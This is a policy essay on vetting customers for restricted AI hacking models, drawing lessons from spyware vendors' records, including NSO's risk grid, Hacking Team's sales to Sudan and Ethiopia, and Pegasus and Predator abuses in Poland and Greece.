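# Customer vetting for dangerous AI capabilities and the record of the spyware industry

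## What does it mean to vet a customer for a dangerous capability?

Customer vetting means checking a buyer before granting access to a product and continuing to check for as long as the access lasts. Companies that sell hacking tools to police forces and intelligence services have done some form of it for about two decades. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began vetting customers for their strongest hacking models, which had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that neither company wanted to offer the full ability to everyone who could pay.

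Spyware vendors and AI developers both sell capabilities that can serve legitimate or harmful ends. A program that lets a detective read a kidnapper's messages will work just as well on a journalist's. Similarly, a model that helps a hospital find and fix a hole in its network can find the same hole for an attacker. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls such capabilities dual-use. The risk therefore depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model.

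Governments have tried controlling the tool instead of the buyer. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary export-control agreement that now has 42 members, added "intrusion software" to their control list. *Regulating Commercial Spyware* (Lubin, 2023) recounts how technologists and human rights advocates complained that the wording covered testing tools that defenders need and still missed some spyware. The members later negotiated exemptions. Better drafting probably would not have fully solved the problem, because defenders and attackers often use the same code, and no definition of the code can separate their tools. Preventing misuse therefore depends a good deal on the choice of customer.

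### The tools and their sellers

A vulnerability is a security hole in software or hardware. An exploit is code, or a technique, that uses such a hole to gain access or control. If no fix exists when someone discovers the hole, it is a zero-day, and even a fully updated phone is vulnerable. Private companies are a serious source of zero-day exploits. *Countering cyber proliferation* (DeSombre, Shires and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 129 that Google's researchers had recorded in real attacks since 2014. Investigators had publicly attributed 72 of them, including 14 to private companies, more than to any single state.

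Spyware is software that secretly takes data from a target's device, usually after getting in through an exploit. The operator can collect passwords, contacts and messages, listen to live calls, and switch on the camera and microphone. Police want it mainly because they can't read encrypted messages intercepted by a wiretap, but can use spyware to read them on the sender's or recipient's phone, where they appear in plain text. *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), from DFRLab, a research lab at the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, counted at least 80 of the world's 195 countries as known buyers. By April 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the number at around 100, according to SOFX's *NCSC CEO Warns “Cybersecurity Naivety” Must End* (2026).

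An offensive-cyber vendor is any company that sells tools for breaking into devices or networks, spyware and exploits included. Much of the public record concerns five of them:

- NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, the best-known phone spyware.
- Hacking Team was an Italian spyware maker whose internal files leaked in 2015.
- Intellexa, the group behind the spyware Predator, is a web of holding companies and vendors, as Atlantic Council's *Markets matter* (2024) describes it.
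- Paragon, founded in Israel, makes a rival to Pegasus called Graphite.
- Cellebrite, also Israeli, sells equipment that extracts data from phones the police already have in their hands, so it is an offensive-cyber vendor without being chiefly a spyware company.

On the AI side, the product is a restricted model, which is an AI model, or a less guarded setting of one, that only approved customers may use. For ordinary customers, the developer runs a safeguard classifier, a program that scans requests and answers and blocks or flags the dangerous ones. Approved customers face fewer blocks or get a separate model trained to refuse less. Their access tier, or level of approval, determines how far these restrictions are relaxed and which tasks they may use the model for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, which run from defensive work up to attack tests on systems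 such as power grids. Nobody vets the users of an open-weight model, because anyone can download its files and run them without the developer's approval.

### Four things a vetter may try to establish

States have already written down most of what a customer check might cover. The Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic initiative launched in 2024 to address the market in hacking tools, produced a voluntary code of practice for governments. States that support the code commit to licensing exports only to a specific end user and for a defined lawful purpose, and to considering the risk that the tool will spread beyond that user. They also commit to encouraging everyone who handles such tools to maintain robust security around them. For a seller, these commitments amount to four questions: who the customer is, whether it has legal authority, whether it can keep the tool secure, and what it will use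 the tool for.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks usually mean the part of vetting that establishes who the customer is. The term comes from the identity and background checks that banks must make. A passport and a live photograph are often enough to identify a person. Identifying an organisation is harder because the buyer who signs the contract may not be the end user, the person or body that operates the tool. According to a European Parliament inquiry that Lubin quotes, governments often buy spyware through middlemen and proxies to hide their involvement. In those cases, a vetter who checks only the name on the contract identifies the middleman and misses the government.

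Legal authority is the right to do what the tool does. A police force gets it from a statute and, in most countries with working courts, from a warrant for each target. A security-testing company gets it from the owner of the system it will attack. A seller can confirm that a customer has a general right to use the tool without knowing whether the customer has the right to use it against a particular target. States pose a further problem because a government can often pass a law giving itself a power it lacks.

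Whether the customer can keep the tool secure is the most technical of the four questions and perhaps the easiest to check. The vetter can ask how staff log in, who controls the laptops, and how often access keys change. These controls guard against outsiders and rogue employees, but they don't show that the customer is honest. An intelligence service that spies on the opposition may well have excellent security.

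The remaining criterion is intended use, which requires the seller to predict what the applicant will do. The seller can inspect registration papers, statutes and login systems when the customer applies, but it can't inspect future conduct. It has to rely on the applicant's description of its plans, the applicant's past record if there is one, and whatever it can learn about who supervises the applicant.

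A hypothetical applicant shows how much these can differ. A penetration-testing firm with fourteen employees, which clients pay to break into their systems and report what it finds, applies for access to a model that will write working exploits. The directors show their passports, and the company register confirms their names and shareholdings. The firm supplies signed contracts in which a regional bank and a clinic permit attacks on their networks on stated dates. Its staff have passed background checks and log in with hardware keys on laptops that the firm controls. The developer rightly approves the application on this evidence.

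Five months later, a property company offers the firm four times its usual fee to read a rival bidder's email. The firm accepts and uses the same accounts, laptops and careful staff. Every document in its file is still genuine, but the contracts covered the bank and the clinic. When it vetted the firm, the developer had no reason to ask for the rival bidder's permission, because no one had yet thought of attacking that company.

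The firm could also have been telling the truth when it applied. If it had no such plan then, a more searching interview would have found nothing. A state agency can fail in the same way and be harder to catch, because it may have a valid warrant, obtained on a thin pretext, for the phone of a reporter who embarrassed a minister.

### The jobs that follow

If a seller cannot establish a customer's intended use before granting access, it has to act afterwards. Vetting in the full sense therefore includes four tasks: admitting customers, auditing them, revoking access and controlling diversion.

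Admission is the decision whether to let an applicant in, and at which tier. The seller can err by approving a customer who will misuse the tool (a false acceptance) or by rejecting one who would not (a false refusal). False refusals are less visible but also do harm, such as when a water company's security team goes without a model that its attackers may have found another way to use. Tightening the rules to reduce false acceptances tends to increase false refusals, unless the seller also gets better evidence.

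Auditing means checking, through logs or inspection, what a customer did with the tool. It bears directly on intended use because it replaces a prediction with a record, which the customer must not be able to alter. Lubin describes a 2023 proposal by Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the United Nations special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights, that all spyware keep a permanent log of its operator's actions, together with a mark identifying the producer and the original customer. For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent is the stored text of requests and answers. Zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer does not store that text, makes auditing harder. OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models for customers who want zero data retention, and Anthropic requires storage for its programme, with some exemptions.

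Revocation means ending a customer's access after granting it. The seller needs a reason to revoke access and a technical means of doing so, such as closing the account or using a kill switch, which Ní Aoláin also proposed. A seller that does not audit its customers will learn of abuse only from outsiders, if at all, and outsiders are badly placed to discover it: the European Parliament inquiry found that most victims of spyware could get no information about their own cases from the authorities. If the seller waits for a newspaper to report abuse before revoking access, the people in the story have already been harmed.

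Diversion controls concern people who never applied for access. Diversion occurs when a tool, access to it or its output passes from an approved customer or supplier to someone who is not approved. Leakage is the loss of the tool or access to it through theft, a breach or an insider. Diversion usually happens through commercial channels, such as resellers, which sell access onward with or without the developer's permission. Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) calls brokers and resellers essential to the spyware supply chain and finds that their opacity leaves a gap in current policy. Anthropic forbids approved customers to serve others through the programme without separate approval, and those who do so risk removal.

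Even the outputs of an AI model are worth diverting, because a customer can use them to train a weaker model. This is called distillation, and it can copy part of the stronger model's capability without access to its files. Revoking the customer's access then stops further copying but does not disable the copy already made.

### The comparison with spyware

The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (July 2026) makes the most direct case for using the spyware trade to understand AI access. It criticizes the practice of controlling access by lists of countries and companies. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to the Chinese military. The sales were still legal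 because American export rules for AI did not cover the subsidiaries of listed firms.

On this argument, the same thing happened earlier with spyware. After the Wassenaar members added it to their list, some states stayed outside the arrangement, others enforced it loosely, and vendors set up companies wherever the rules were weaker. A fixed list does not keep up with changing corporate structures. The Atlantic Council wants to keep export controls, but it also wants regulators to cover the whole chain of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, with disclosure of the real owners at each link. It also recommends tracking key individuals from one company to the next, screening American investment in offensive AI abroad, and acting together with allies.

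This is convincing about identity and diversion, its subjects, but it does not cover intended use. Full disclosure of ownership would not have stopped the fourteen-person testing firm, whose owners were already on the public register.

The parallel is also loose, because the spyware sellers moved to get away from a licensing authority, while in the AI cases the sellers stayed in the United States and the buyers went through Singapore. A vendor that relocates wants the sale. An AI developer has mixed motives, since it earns money from the account but has a strong reason to find out if the customer is using it to build a competing model. The Singapore cases therefore show a hole in the export rules, but they provide little evidence of how well a developer can check a customer when it wants to.

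The clearest difference between the two industries is their customers. Spyware buyers are mostly states, and there are few of them. According to figures Lubin cites, Israel cut the number of countries its companies could sell to from 110 to 37 when it tightened its export rules in late 2021. Even with several agencies buying in each country, a vendor could know every customer by name. But many of those customers control the police and prosecutors who would have to investigate them. AI companies have far more customers, mostly firms and individuals, who do not control the courts they answer to. In April 2026, OpenAI was already expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it planned to automate more of the checking over time.

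## What did spyware vendors check before a sale?

NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* is probably the fullest public account of how a spyware vendor chooses its customers. The company wrote it partly to defend itself, and outsiders can't check most of it, but it describes a procedure in enough detail to criticise. Most of the industry discloses less. The Business & Human Rights Centre reported in *Hidden risk is the most expensive*, its January 2026 guide for investors, that 80% of the 41 surveillance companies it examined had no public human rights policy.

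NSO started in 2010 and adopted a human rights policy in September 2019. It introduced the due diligence procedure described below in April 2020, after years of selling Pegasus. It had a Business Ethics Committee before then.

### How NSO rated a buyer

Sales staff first find a possible customer and, unless they have already ruled it out as too risky, ask the compliance team for permission to pursue it. The compliance team then rates the country and the deal separately.

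NSO Group's team gives the customer's country a single score from 1 to 100, according to its *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023). The score combines published indices of press freedom, corruption, political stability and the rule of law, from sources including Freedom House, Transparency International and the World Bank.

The deal gets a letter from A to D, with D the riskiest. The letter depends on the product, the type of agency and its mission, the length of the licence and, in the 2021 version, the number of phones the agency could monitor at once. The score and the letter together give a risk class, using this grid from the 2023 report:

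| Country score | Deal rated A | Deal rated B | Deal rated C | Deal rated D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | Low | Low | Moderate | No engagement |
| 46–60 | Low | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| 26–45 | Moderate | Moderate | Elevated | No engagement |
| Below 25 | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement | No engagement |

NSO raised the minimum score from 20 to 25 in 2021. It also keeps a list of countries it won't sell to under any circumstances. The list had 58 countries in 2023.

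A country score is a sensible starting point, since a government that jails reporters is more likely to spy on them. But a fraud squad and a domestic intelligence service in the same country get the same score, and only the letter can separate them. Most of the factors behind the letter concern how much damage the deal could do, rather than how likely the agency is to do it.

The compliance team next gathers evidence, and it investigates more thoroughly when the risk class is higher. It checks sanctions lists, searches the press in English and the local language, and studies the country's surveillance law. It may also commission an opinion from a local lawyer, hire an investigations firm or ask governments for their views. Those who fill in questionnaires include NSO's sales manager, its technical support staff, any partner company in the deal and the agency itself. All of them except the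 support staff presumably want the sale to go through.

NSO Group has the least evidence about how a customer intends to use its spyware, with little to go on beyond the country's record and the buying agency's own answers. The company acknowledges that due diligence and strong contracts don't guarantee responsible use, and that it can't monitor what customers do in real time.

### Who decided, and what the customer promised

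NSO's general counsel decides the final risk class. A management committee then approves or refuses the sale. In 2021 its members were the chief executive, the chief product officer and the general counsel. By 2023 the head of the client business division, whose job is to bring in customers, had replaced the chief product officer on the committee.

The riskiest sales, and any on which the managers disagree, go to a board committee that can veto them. In 2021 its five members were NSO's chief executive, general counsel and executive chairman, and two people from Novalpina Capital, the private equity firm that then owned NSO. One of the two was a founding partner of Novalpina, and the other was a senior adviser who chaired the committee and whom NSO described as independent. By 2023 the independent director was Yuval Karniel, a specialist in media law whom NSO had named two years earlier as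 one of its outside advisers. The general counsel, who classifies the risk of a sale and votes on it, therefore votes again if it goes to the board committee.

An agency that passes NSO's checks signs a contract, and NSO published an extract of it in 2021. The agency promises to obey its own country's law, including any requirement for a warrant, and to use Pegasus only against terrorism and serious crime. It also promises not to target people for their political opinions, religion or lawful defence of human rights. An independent authority must approve surveillance in writing. If someone alleges abuse, the agency must investigate and tell NSO what it finds.

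The contract's definitions are better than one might expect. If a country's law defines terrorism in a materially different way, the contract's definition prevails, so a government can't make its critics permitted targets just by passing a law that calls them terrorists. By 2023 NSO's definition of a national security threat also excluded embarrassing a government or exposing its wrongdoing, which on paper protects a reporter who has embarrassed a minister.

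But a signature is weak evidence of intentions, because an agency that plans to spy on reporters will sign as readily as one that doesn't. The clauses matter mostly later, when they give NSO Group grounds for ending the contract. NSO concedes that even then there are "obvious and serious limits" to what a private company can demand of a sovereign government.

### Hacking Team's policy and its sale to Sudan

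NSO's internal deliberations over particular sales are mostly private, but the 2015 leak put some 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails and documents online. Readers can therefore compare what Hacking Team told the public about its vetting with what its executives wrote to each other.

Hacking Team published a customer policy in 2013. The company promised to sell only to governments and to limit misuse by contract. It also promised to monitor the news for reports of abuse by existing or potential customers, as Human Rights Watch (2015) noted. According to Hacking Team's *Partner Policy*, written for its resellers, the company also reviewed buyers before a sale for "objective evidence or credible concerns" that they would use its spyware to violate human rights. The policy also mentions a panel of technical experts and legal advisers, described as "unique in our industry", that reviewed potential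 sales.

The outside advice that The Intercept (2015) found in the leaked files was narrower than this. The international law firm Bird & Bird told Hacking Team twice a year which countries Italian law allowed it to sell to. The lawyers also summarised human rights groups' views of many of the client countries, but said they had made no legal assessment in these summaries.

In 2013 the company asked the lawyers specifically whether it could legally export to Bahrain. They found no legal bar, but noted that the European Union and human rights groups had repeatedly criticised Bahrain's government for violating freedom of expression. Bahrain's defence ministry bought the spyware that year. The lawyers had been asked only whether the sale was legal, although the company had promised in its published policy to consider abuse as well.

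The clearest case is Sudan, whose National Intelligence and Security Service paid Hacking Team €960,000 in 2012 for its spyware, Remote Control System. The sale came before the company published its policy, so it wasn't strictly a breach. But the relationship continued under the policy, and in January 2014 a Hacking Team engineer was training the Sudanese officers.

In June 2014 a United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on Sudan wrote to Hacking Team to ask about its sales there. The company ignored the letter for months. That autumn the Italian government froze all its exports, citing information about possible use for internal repression. In November the chief operating officer, Giancarlo Russo, described Sudan as "unofficially suspended, on-hold". He said this was because the company was discussing export limits with the Italian ministry and Sudan was the most sensitive country under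 discussion. Hacking Team cut off Sudan's service on 24 November.

In January 2015, Hacking Team told the UN panel that it was not currently selling to Sudan, which by then was true. It refused to disclose earlier sales, saying they were confidential. "We absolutely need to avoid being mentioned in these documents", Russo wrote to colleagues. A lawyer advising the company suggested that it should be no more accountable for its sales to Sudan than someone who sold sandwiches there.

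Of the four questions a vetter can ask, Sudan would have passed the one about identity, because the buyer really was a state intelligence service. A state can usually show legal authority too. The officers' computer skills should have raised doubts about whether they could keep the tool secure. On intended use, the UN panel saw at once that the software might be used in the Darfur conflict, and any reviewer looking for "credible concerns" could have found one in a newspaper. As far as the emails show, the company acted because its own government pressured it.

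Hacking Team (2015) defended itself in a letter to Human Rights Watch, which had asked about another customer, Ethiopia. The company said it had followed the law and its own policy, and pointed out that the leak was incomplete because it had no record of phone calls or discussions in meetings. That is a fair point, and someone may have objected to Sudan in a conversation that wasn't recorded, but Sudan still kept the software for about two years.

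### Selling only to democracies

Paragon says it sells only to a select group of democracies, which is a simpler rule than either of the other two companies had. A salesperson would find it harder to argue around this rule than around a score based partly on interviews, and the rule would have stopped Hacking Team from selling to Sudan.

The Business & Human Rights Centre has heard the general claim from many surveillance companies and calls such assurances "reputational cover, not risk controls". That seems a little harsh, since refusing every dictatorship must prevent some abuse. But the rule is a country score with a high threshold, and it has the same weakness as NSO's grid because it covers the state and not the agency. Forensic researchers reported finding Paragon's spyware on the phones of Italian journalists. The Italian government denied using it against journalists, and its contract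 with Paragon has since ended.

Someone also has to decide which countries count as democracies. In 2021, NSO could have claimed to sell mostly to democracies, because most of its customers were in the European Union or the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. But that year the Pegasus Project, a journalistic investigation based on leaked phone numbers, identified Hungary and Mexico among the countries using NSO's Pegasus spyware against people such as journalists and political opponents. Hungary belongs to both the EU and the OECD, and Mexico belongs to the OECD.

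### The buyer pays the vetter

All three companies have a conflict of interest because they earn their money from the buyers they check. A vendor that refuses a doubtful customer loses a known sum immediately, while the harm from accepting one is uncertain, comes later and falls mostly on strangers. Even without corruption, a manager who has to meet a payroll will tend to find the doubtful customer acceptable.

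Hacking Team's emails show its executives weighing revenue against evidence of apparent misuse. In 2015 researchers at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, reported that Ethiopia had apparently used the company's software against journalists abroad, for the second time in little over a year. Daniele Milan, the operations chief, wanted to close the account. "But I know that 700k is a relevant sum", he wrote in another email. A few months earlier the chief executive had put the company's spending at about 500k a month, so that sum would cover roughly six weeks. The Intercept reports that the executives decided to reinstate the licence and in May proposed a new contract with more training and supervision. Hacking Team says it suspended Ethiopia in autumn 2014 and ended the relationship in 2015.

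Milan complained of Ethiopia's "reckless and clumsy usage". The company's American spokesman also thought the real issue was incompetence, because the Ethiopians had reused an email address and so exposed the product. A vendor that follows its commercial interest will want to drop customers who get caught, but it has much less reason to drop one that spies on journalists carefully.

There is also a commercial case for strict vetting. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies named. In 2022 the consultancy managing the fund that owned NSO described the company as "valueless", a claim NSO called baseless. The accounting firm EY had reportedly valued it at $2.3 billion in July 2021. If bad customers can do anything like that much damage, a far-sighted owner would refuse them. But the penalty came years after many of the sales,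 and a sales manager trying to meet that year's target probably wouldn't have given it much weight.

### Did they turn down real money?

Vendors reply that they do refuse business, and NSO Group has published figures. It says that by mid-2021 it had rejected more than $300 million in sales on human rights grounds, and that between May 2020 and April 2021 it refused about 15% of new opportunities for Pegasus. From 2021 to 2023, it says it refused about 10% of new opportunities. Those refusals made up roughly 35% of the value of the deals submitted for review, or more than $80 million a year.

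The last two percentages are the best evidence in NSO's favour. If they cover the same applications, the average refused deal was worth nearly five times the average approved one, which suggests that NSO was willing to turn away valuable customers.

But these sums are presumably estimates of what the deals would have brought in, and some would have fallen through anyway. NSO also needs an Israeli export licence for each Pegasus sale, and Israel has refused some of its applications. Once Israel had shortened its list of permitted countries, NSO lost nothing by rejecting a buyer from a country not on it. Stricter vetting or stricter licensing could also explain why NSO's customer list shrank from 60 customers in 40 countries in the 2021 report to 56 in 31 countries in the 2023 one.

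Cancelled contracts are better evidence that a vendor gave up revenue, because those customers had already agreed to pay. The Jerusalem Post reported in 2021 that NSO had dropped five clients since 2016, at a cost of $100 million. The count had been three in December 2019. NSO wrote in its 2023 report that it had suspended or terminated six customers in the previous two years and lost $57 million in revenue. Elsewhere in the report, it counts six terminations since January 2021, a longer period, and doesn't explain the difference.

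If those losses are accurate, NSO did give up real money. They also count against its screening, since it had approved every one of these customers. It is impossible to tell whether NSO chose better customers under the 2020 procedure than before, because it doesn't reveal when it approved the ones it later dropped. The useful number would be the share of customers approved under the new procedure who later misused Pegasus, preferably for each risk class, but neither report includes it.

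NSO doesn't name the customers it has dropped either. When Human Rights Watch asked whether someone had used Pegasus against Lama Fakih, one of its senior staff, NSO answered that it had seen no evidence of targeting by an existing customer. Human Rights Watch (2022) pointed out that a former customer could have done it, and without a list of terminated clients there was no way to find out.

NSO has since disclosed less about its customers. Its January 2026 report gives no figures for customers refused or dropped, and no longer includes the company's total number of customers, according to The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking*. A few weeks earlier, the Business & Human Rights Centre had invited NSO to answer the questions it thinks investors should ask surveillance companies. NSO answered none of them, according to the Centre's *NSO Group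 responded to investor guide on high-risk technologies*, and instead sent a general statement about weighing the risks of the technology against the lives it saves.

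## Why did customers who passed the checks misuse the tools?

A seller can identify a customer correctly and still learn little about how the customer will behave. Poland is the clearest example. NSO Group's customer there was a real law-enforcement agency, yet Pegasus infected the phone of the senator running the opposition's election campaign. In Greece, operators sent Predator links to ministers, journalists and the chief of the armed forces. That case is less clear, because people still dispute who bought the spyware four years after the scandal broke.

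### Pegasus in Poland

The Polish buyer was the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, a police agency. It bought Pegasus in 2017, when the Law and Justice party (PiS) governed the country. The government and the party's leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, first denied the purchase and then confirmed it in January 2022. That month a former head of the state audit office showed a Senate committee two invoices for the spyware.

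The European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023) describes how the bureau paid for the spyware with 25 million zlotys from the Justice Fund, which the justice ministry ran for victims of crime. Polish law allows only the state budget to finance the bureau, so the inquiry concluded that the purchase was itself illegal. Members of parliament approved a change to the fund's financial plan but later complained that nobody had mentioned spyware to them. The invoices came from an intermediary, the Warsaw IT company Matic. NSO may not have known about the victims' fund, but it presumably knew that a police agency was buying through an intermediary.

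Citizen Lab and the Associated Press identified the first three known targets. The European Parliament's *Draft report of the Investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2022) gives these counts:

| Target | Position | Attacks | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krzysztof Brejza | Senator running the campaign of the opposition party Civic Platform | 33 | 26 April to 23 October 2019 |
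| Roman Giertych | Lawyer to the opposition leader, Donald Tusk | Up to 18 | September to December 2019 |
| Ewa Wrzosek | Prosecutor in a group defending prosecutors' independence | Up to 6 | 24 June to 19 August 2020 |

Most of the attacks on Giertych came just before the parliamentary election of 13 October 2019. Wrzosek had been investigating whether it was safe to hold a presidential election during the pandemic. Her superiors took the case from her and sent her to another town at 48 hours' notice, and the attacks on her began after she returned to Warsaw. By then NSO had introduced its stricter due diligence procedure, but Poland was already a customer.

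When the draft appeared in November 2022, the authorities had not charged any of the three or summoned them for questioning. State television had broadcast material from Brejza's phone, which is hard to reconcile with a security operation because leaking the results of one would have been a serious crime.

Poland required a judge's approval for surveillance, but the judge saw only what the security service chose to submit. This was often a summary, which sometimes left out the target's name, profession and suspected offence. A judge who doesn't know that the target is running an election campaign has no reason to ask about it. In 2022 it was still unclear whether judges had approved the attacks on these three people.

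PiS lost power in December 2023, and a parliamentary commission has since been examining how its government used Pegasus. Zbigniew Ziobro, who was justice minister when the government bought the spyware, avoided the commission for more than a year. In September 2025 police took him off a plane at Warsaw airport and brought him to testify, according to Notes from Poland's *Former Polish justice minister taken by police from plane to testify* (2025).

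Polish prosecutors have charged former security chiefs over the use of Pegasus spyware. One of them, Maciej Materka, ran military counter-intelligence. In a statement dated 25 February 2026, included in Notes from Poland's *Poland charges former security chiefs over use of Pegasus spyware* (2026), he wrote that prosecutors had accused him of exceeding his powers in his service's use of Pegasus, and that he did not admit the offence. The invoices named the anti-corruption bureau, not his service, so a seller that had vetted only the bureau would have missed one of the end users.

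### Predator in Greece

Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, was the first reported victim in Greece. The National Intelligence Service (EYP) began an official wiretap on his phone on 1 June 2020. On 31 July, someone sent him a Predator link. The wiretap stopped in August, on the day he asked the communications privacy regulator whether anyone was listening. Another message infected his phone in July 2021. Citizen Lab later examined the phone and confirmed the infection. It did the same for Artemis Seaford, a former manager at Meta, according to Citizen Lab's *Intellexa Founder, Three Others Sentenced to 8 Years in Prison* (2026).

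Greece's data protection authority found most of the other victims by tracing the infected text messages. Its investigation began in July 2022 and produced a list of 116 phone numbers, some of which belonged to disposable phones that the operators had apparently used for testing. Excluding those, the authority counted more than 225 attempts on 94 numbers belonging to 87 people or companies, according to To Vima's *These are the common targets of Greek National Security Agency NSA Predator*.

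A deputy Supreme Court prosecutor and two technical experts then compared the list with EYP's wiretaps. They found that EYP had officially tapped 27 of the 87, including 22 at about the same time as the Predator attempts. The experts reportedly concluded that the overlap was a coincidence.

That is difficult to believe, mainly because of the dates. EYP began tapping two Athens lawyers on 22 June 2021, and both received Predator messages three days later. The overlap between the two sets of targets is weaker evidence. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it, since Greece has about ten million people, and even if EYP had been tapping 50,000 of them, a random list of 87 would have included fewer than one of its targets on average. But an unconnected spy with an interest in Greek politics would also have picked ministers and journalists, so the overlap might show only that two operators had similar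 interests.

Even so, no court has found that EYP or any other state body operated Predator. In 2024 the Supreme Court prosecutor, Georgia Adeilini, found that no state service had bought or used it. But her office never interviewed at least 27 people whom both EYP had tapped and Predator's operators had targeted, according to OCCRP's *Greek Supreme Court chief prosecutor exonerates intel service of spyware attack*. On paper, the buyer was Krikel, a company linked to the businessman Yiannis Lavranos.

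Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, gives a different account. In November 2025 he sued Koukakis for defamation in Israel. A lawyer for the Greek victims disclosed in July 2026 that Dilian's filing describes a legal sale of Predator to Greek state authorities, though Dilian denies any part in illegal surveillance. The Greek government dismissed this as a lawyer's assertions, according to Politis' *New Filing in Israel Reignites Greek Wiretapping Case*. Dilian has an obvious reason to blame the state, because he is appealing a criminal conviction. But a sale to the state would also fit his statement that Intellexa sells only to governments.

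If he is right, the sale should have raised a question about legal authority. Greece has allowed state bodies to use spyware only since 2022, according to *Predatorgate*, a 2026 analysis from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups. The known messages went out in 2020 and 2021. If a vendor had asked a Greek agency then to show its legal power to use Predator, the agency would probably have struggled to give a satisfactory answer.

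On 26 February 2026, an Athens court convicted Dilian, Lavranos and two other people linked to Intellexa of illegally accessing information systems and violating the secrecy of communications. The case involved 87 victims. To Vima reported that each defendant was sentenced to 126 years and eight months, of which they would serve eight years. They remain free pending an appeal due to begin on 11 December 2026.

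The convictions cover only private individuals. The court sent the file back to prosecutors to consider more serious charges, including espionage, but this has not yet led to a case against any official. On 17 November the new Supreme Court prosecutor shelved a complaint from a serving EYP officer who wanted the case reopened, saying it contained no new evidence, according to Skai.gr's *Στο αρχείο η νέα μήνυση για τις υποκλοπές* (2026). Koukakis has taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that the state never investigated properly. Eight victims are also suing Intellexa and people linked to it for €1 million each.

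### What the approval left to the customer

A seller approves a purpose in general terms, and the customer decides what they mean in each case. The PiS government said it needed Pegasus to fight crime and protect national security. Ziobro still defends its use on those grounds. He told the commission that the spyware had played a key part in revealing alleged corruption by two politicians close to Tusk, according to Brussels Signal's *Polish ex-justice minister taken by police to face parliament inquiry* (2025).

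An anti-corruption bureau exists to investigate corrupt politicians, some of whom will belong to the opposition. NSO's published contract terms forbid targeting people for their political opinions, but the bureau still decides whether a senator is a suspect or merely an opponent. The seller would need to see the evidence in the case to tell the difference.

"National security" is even vaguer. It was the stated reason for every EYP wiretap that To Vima examined. The orders last two months, and prosecutors can renew them indefinitely. EYP used them to listen to a financial prosecutor for about two years, and to a comedian, a restorer of religious icons and a retired postman. All four also received Predator messages, or at least appear among the people its operators targeted. The European Parliament found that several governments used the phrase to avoid answering questions about spyware.

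The operators also make far more decisions than the seller. Dilian told a Greek news site that national agencies "define the targets and execute the operation without our knowledge". He meant this as a defence, and it may well be accurate. But it means that his company decided once to sell and reviewed none of the targeting decisions that followed, of which there were at least 87 in Greece in little more than a year. The misuse happened in those later decisions, when a check on the buyer could no longer stop it.

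A change of government could also explain misuse. An approval attaches to an agency and lasts for years, while ministers and agency heads come and go, so a respectable customer can become dangerous without any new sale. In Poland, however, the government had already changed when the bureau bought Pegasus, and the new government's record was public. PiS took office in 2015 and rewrote the police surveillance law in January 2016 without closing the gaps that the constitutional court had told parliament to fix. It also broke with the custom of letting the opposition chair the parliamentary committee that oversees the security services. The minister in charge of those services had a 2015 conviction for abuse of power, for which the president had pardoned him.

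The Greek sequence is similar. EYP came under the prime minister's direct oversight in 2019, his nephew was the official responsible for it, and the first known Predator messages followed in 2020. The government had to change the law to get around a problem with the formal qualifications of the person it chose to run EYP, according to To Vima's *10 points raising questions in Greece's Predator case*. In both countries, a seller could have seen the warning signs by reading the newspapers, though it could not have known which phones the operators would attack.

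Domestic oversight might have caught the misuse later, but it was weak in both places. In March 2021 the Greek privacy regulator asked EYP's supervising prosecutor whether the law required telling Koukakis about his wiretap. Three weeks later the government retroactively changed the law to forbid such disclosures. To Vima reported that an earlier supervising prosecutor had signed eleven EYP requests that coincided with attempts to install Predator. He declined to answer parliament's questions about the wiretapping, citing confidentiality, and later became the Supreme Court's top prosecutor.

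In Poland, prosecutors answered to Ziobro, who was also prosecutor general. They refused to investigate the attack on Wrzosek until a Warsaw court ordered them to in September 2022.

Ordinary oversight also works badly for spyware because of what spyware collects. A wiretap collects calls from the day it starts, but spyware also gives the operator old messages, files and passwords, so a court order with a start date and a time limit restrains it much less. A judge who approves three weeks of surveillance may in effect give the operator several years of someone's messages and files.

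### Can a seller screen by type of country?

Poland and Greece would qualify under a rule that allows sales only to democracies, since both hold competitive elections and belong to the EU. So would many other buyers. DFRLab notes that 14 of the 27 EU states have bought spyware from NSO alone. In an interview that Lubin quotes, NSO co-founder Shalev Hulio said that "almost all governments" in Europe used the company's tools.

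NSO told the European Parliament's inquiry that it had ended its contracts with two EU customer countries, which it didn't name but most people assume were Poland and Hungary. Spain is a third case. EDRi describes Spanish authorities spying on at least 65 people in the Catalangate scandal, over which courts have indicted several NSO executives. If all three were among NSO's 14 customer countries in the EU, at least 21% of those countries misused Pegasus. The other eleven may not have misused it, or may not have been caught. Even 21% is a poor result for a group of countries that would have been approved with little scrutiny under a democracy rule.

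Country screening still does some good. Lubin lists eleven governments that have used surveillance tools for gross human rights abuses. A seller that dealt only with democracies would have turned away about eight of them, including Saudi Arabia, Rwanda and Azerbaijan, depending on how it defined a democracy.

Hungary, India and Mexico, which are also on Lubin's list, would probably have passed the same broad test as Poland. Mexico was the biggest user of Pegasus, according to a 2023 New York Times investigation that DFRLab cites. A rule that excludes eight abusive governments but admits the biggest user may prevent much less abuse than the number of exclusions suggests.

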